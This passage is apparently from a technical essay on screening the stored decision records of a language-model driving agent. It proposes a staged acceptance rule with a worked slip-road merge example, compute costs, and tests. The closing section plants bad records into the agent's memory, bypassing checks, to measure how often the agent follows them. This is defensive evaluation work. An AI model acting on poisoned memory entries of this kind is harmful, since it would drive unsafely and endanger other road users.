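Judging pairs by their average error can also penalise a good pair that the agent uses mainly in difficult situations. Pu and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing the agent's action with the one it had drafted before seeing the record. A record that did not change the action gets neither credit nor blame.

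Collisions would be a poor basis for deleting a choice. A choice that leads to a crash 2% of the time would have a 90% chance of causing none in five uses, and an overly cautious choice might never cause one. The developer would also have to record margins and progress.

### A staged acceptance rule

The following rule combines all of these checks. No published system does this, and nobody has tested the rule as a whole. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a slip road at 20 metres per second, with 150 metres left. In the lane it has to join, a car is 12 metres behind it and travelling at 28 metres per second. The agent merges at once and holds its speed. The other driver brakes immediately, and the session ends without an accident.

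Like XMind, the program picks the riskiest decision of the session, which here is the merge. It also picks a few others at random, which gives it a chance to find needless braking.

The program can check rules and safety margins from the recorded drive, without a replay. The merge forced a car with right of way to brake, and the time to collision (TTC) was 1.5 seconds, so the pair fails this stage. The program still continues, to find a better choice.

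The program replays the situation with the other actions, varying how quickly the other driver reacts. It continues each replay both with the agent's own later decisions and with fixed follow-up policies. The next table shows how hard the other driver would have to brake.

| Choice | Reacts at once | Reacts after 1 s | Reacts after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now, then hold 20 m/s | 2.7 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² | collision |
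| Merge now, then accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |
| Hold 20 m/s, let the car pass, then merge | none | none | none |

XMind's rule would label merging now as recoverable, because accelerating afterwards avoids a collision in every column. But this agent held its speed, and the other car would have hit it if that car's driver had taken 1.5 seconds to react. If the agent waits, the other car is 18 metres ahead after five seconds and pulling away, and the ego vehicle still has 50 metres of slip road. XMind's four-second replays would be too short to show this, so the program needs replays of at least six seconds.

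Waiting delays the merge by a few seconds without any loss of speed. If the other car had been 60 metres back and only slightly faster, merging at once would have been safe and quicker, so the rule should allow it. An alternative should replace the agent's choice only if it is clearly better on safety or conduct, or equally good on both and quicker.

The program stores the decision to let the car pass and the later merge, along with the conditions under which they apply. A much faster car must be close behind in the target lane, and at least 100 metres of slip road must remain. With only 40 metres left, the scene would look much the same, but waiting would force the ego vehicle to brake or stop.

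The program keeps the pair provisionally at first. During further practice, it compares what the agent does with the pair in its memory to what it would have done without it, starting from the same saved state. If the pair makes the driving worse more often than better, the program deletes it. The developer then compares the agent with its whole memory to the same agent without a memory, and repeats this with memories from other practice sessions.

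### Costs

Replays with fixed follow-up policies take little compute because they don't call the language model. Replays in which the agent makes its own decisions take much more. If the program tests the two most promising actions under four traffic conditions, with five further decisions in each replay, it makes 40 calls to the language model, compared with 30 for the whole session. At XMind's average of about 3,100 input tokens per decision, testing one choice would use about 124,000. The program could skip the replays for most pairs that fail the low-compute checks and discard them, which would save tokens but also reduce the number of corrections.

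The rule also requires more human judgement than counting crashes does, because someone has to write the conduct rules, choose the margins and decide which reaction times are realistic.

### Testing the rule with planted errors

A developer can measure how well the rule works by planting known bad pairs. They should all come from sessions without an accident, so that the no-accident rule would accept every one. Examples could include tailgating, a cut-in that avoids a collision only because another driver brakes, an illegal pass of a school bus, needless braking on an empty road, and a sound merge stored with the wrong conditions.

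Suppose the developer mixes 100 such pairs with 900 that human reviewers have approved. If the rule catches 80 of the bad pairs and wrongly rejects 45 of the good ones, the accepted pairs will include 20 bad ones out of 875, or 2.3%, compared with 10% under the no-accident rule. With 100 bad pairs, the 95% interval for the share the rule catches runs from about 71% to 87%. The developer should report the result for each kind of error, since the average could be good even if the rule missed every case of needless braking.

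Someone who did not design the rule should choose the errors, because its designer may choose the ones it was built to catch. The bad pairs also need an independent check, such as human review or a run in a different traffic model, or the test would miss errors that come from the simulator itself.

A second test should put some bad pairs directly into the memory, bypassing the checks. The developer can then count how often the agent follows them, how many uses it takes before the program deletes them, and how many copies remain. Repeating the test with the same number of irrelevant pairs instead would show how much of the change in driving comes from adding text to the prompt. If the agent stops cutting in but drives more slowly everywhere, the rule has replaced one kind of bad driving with another.
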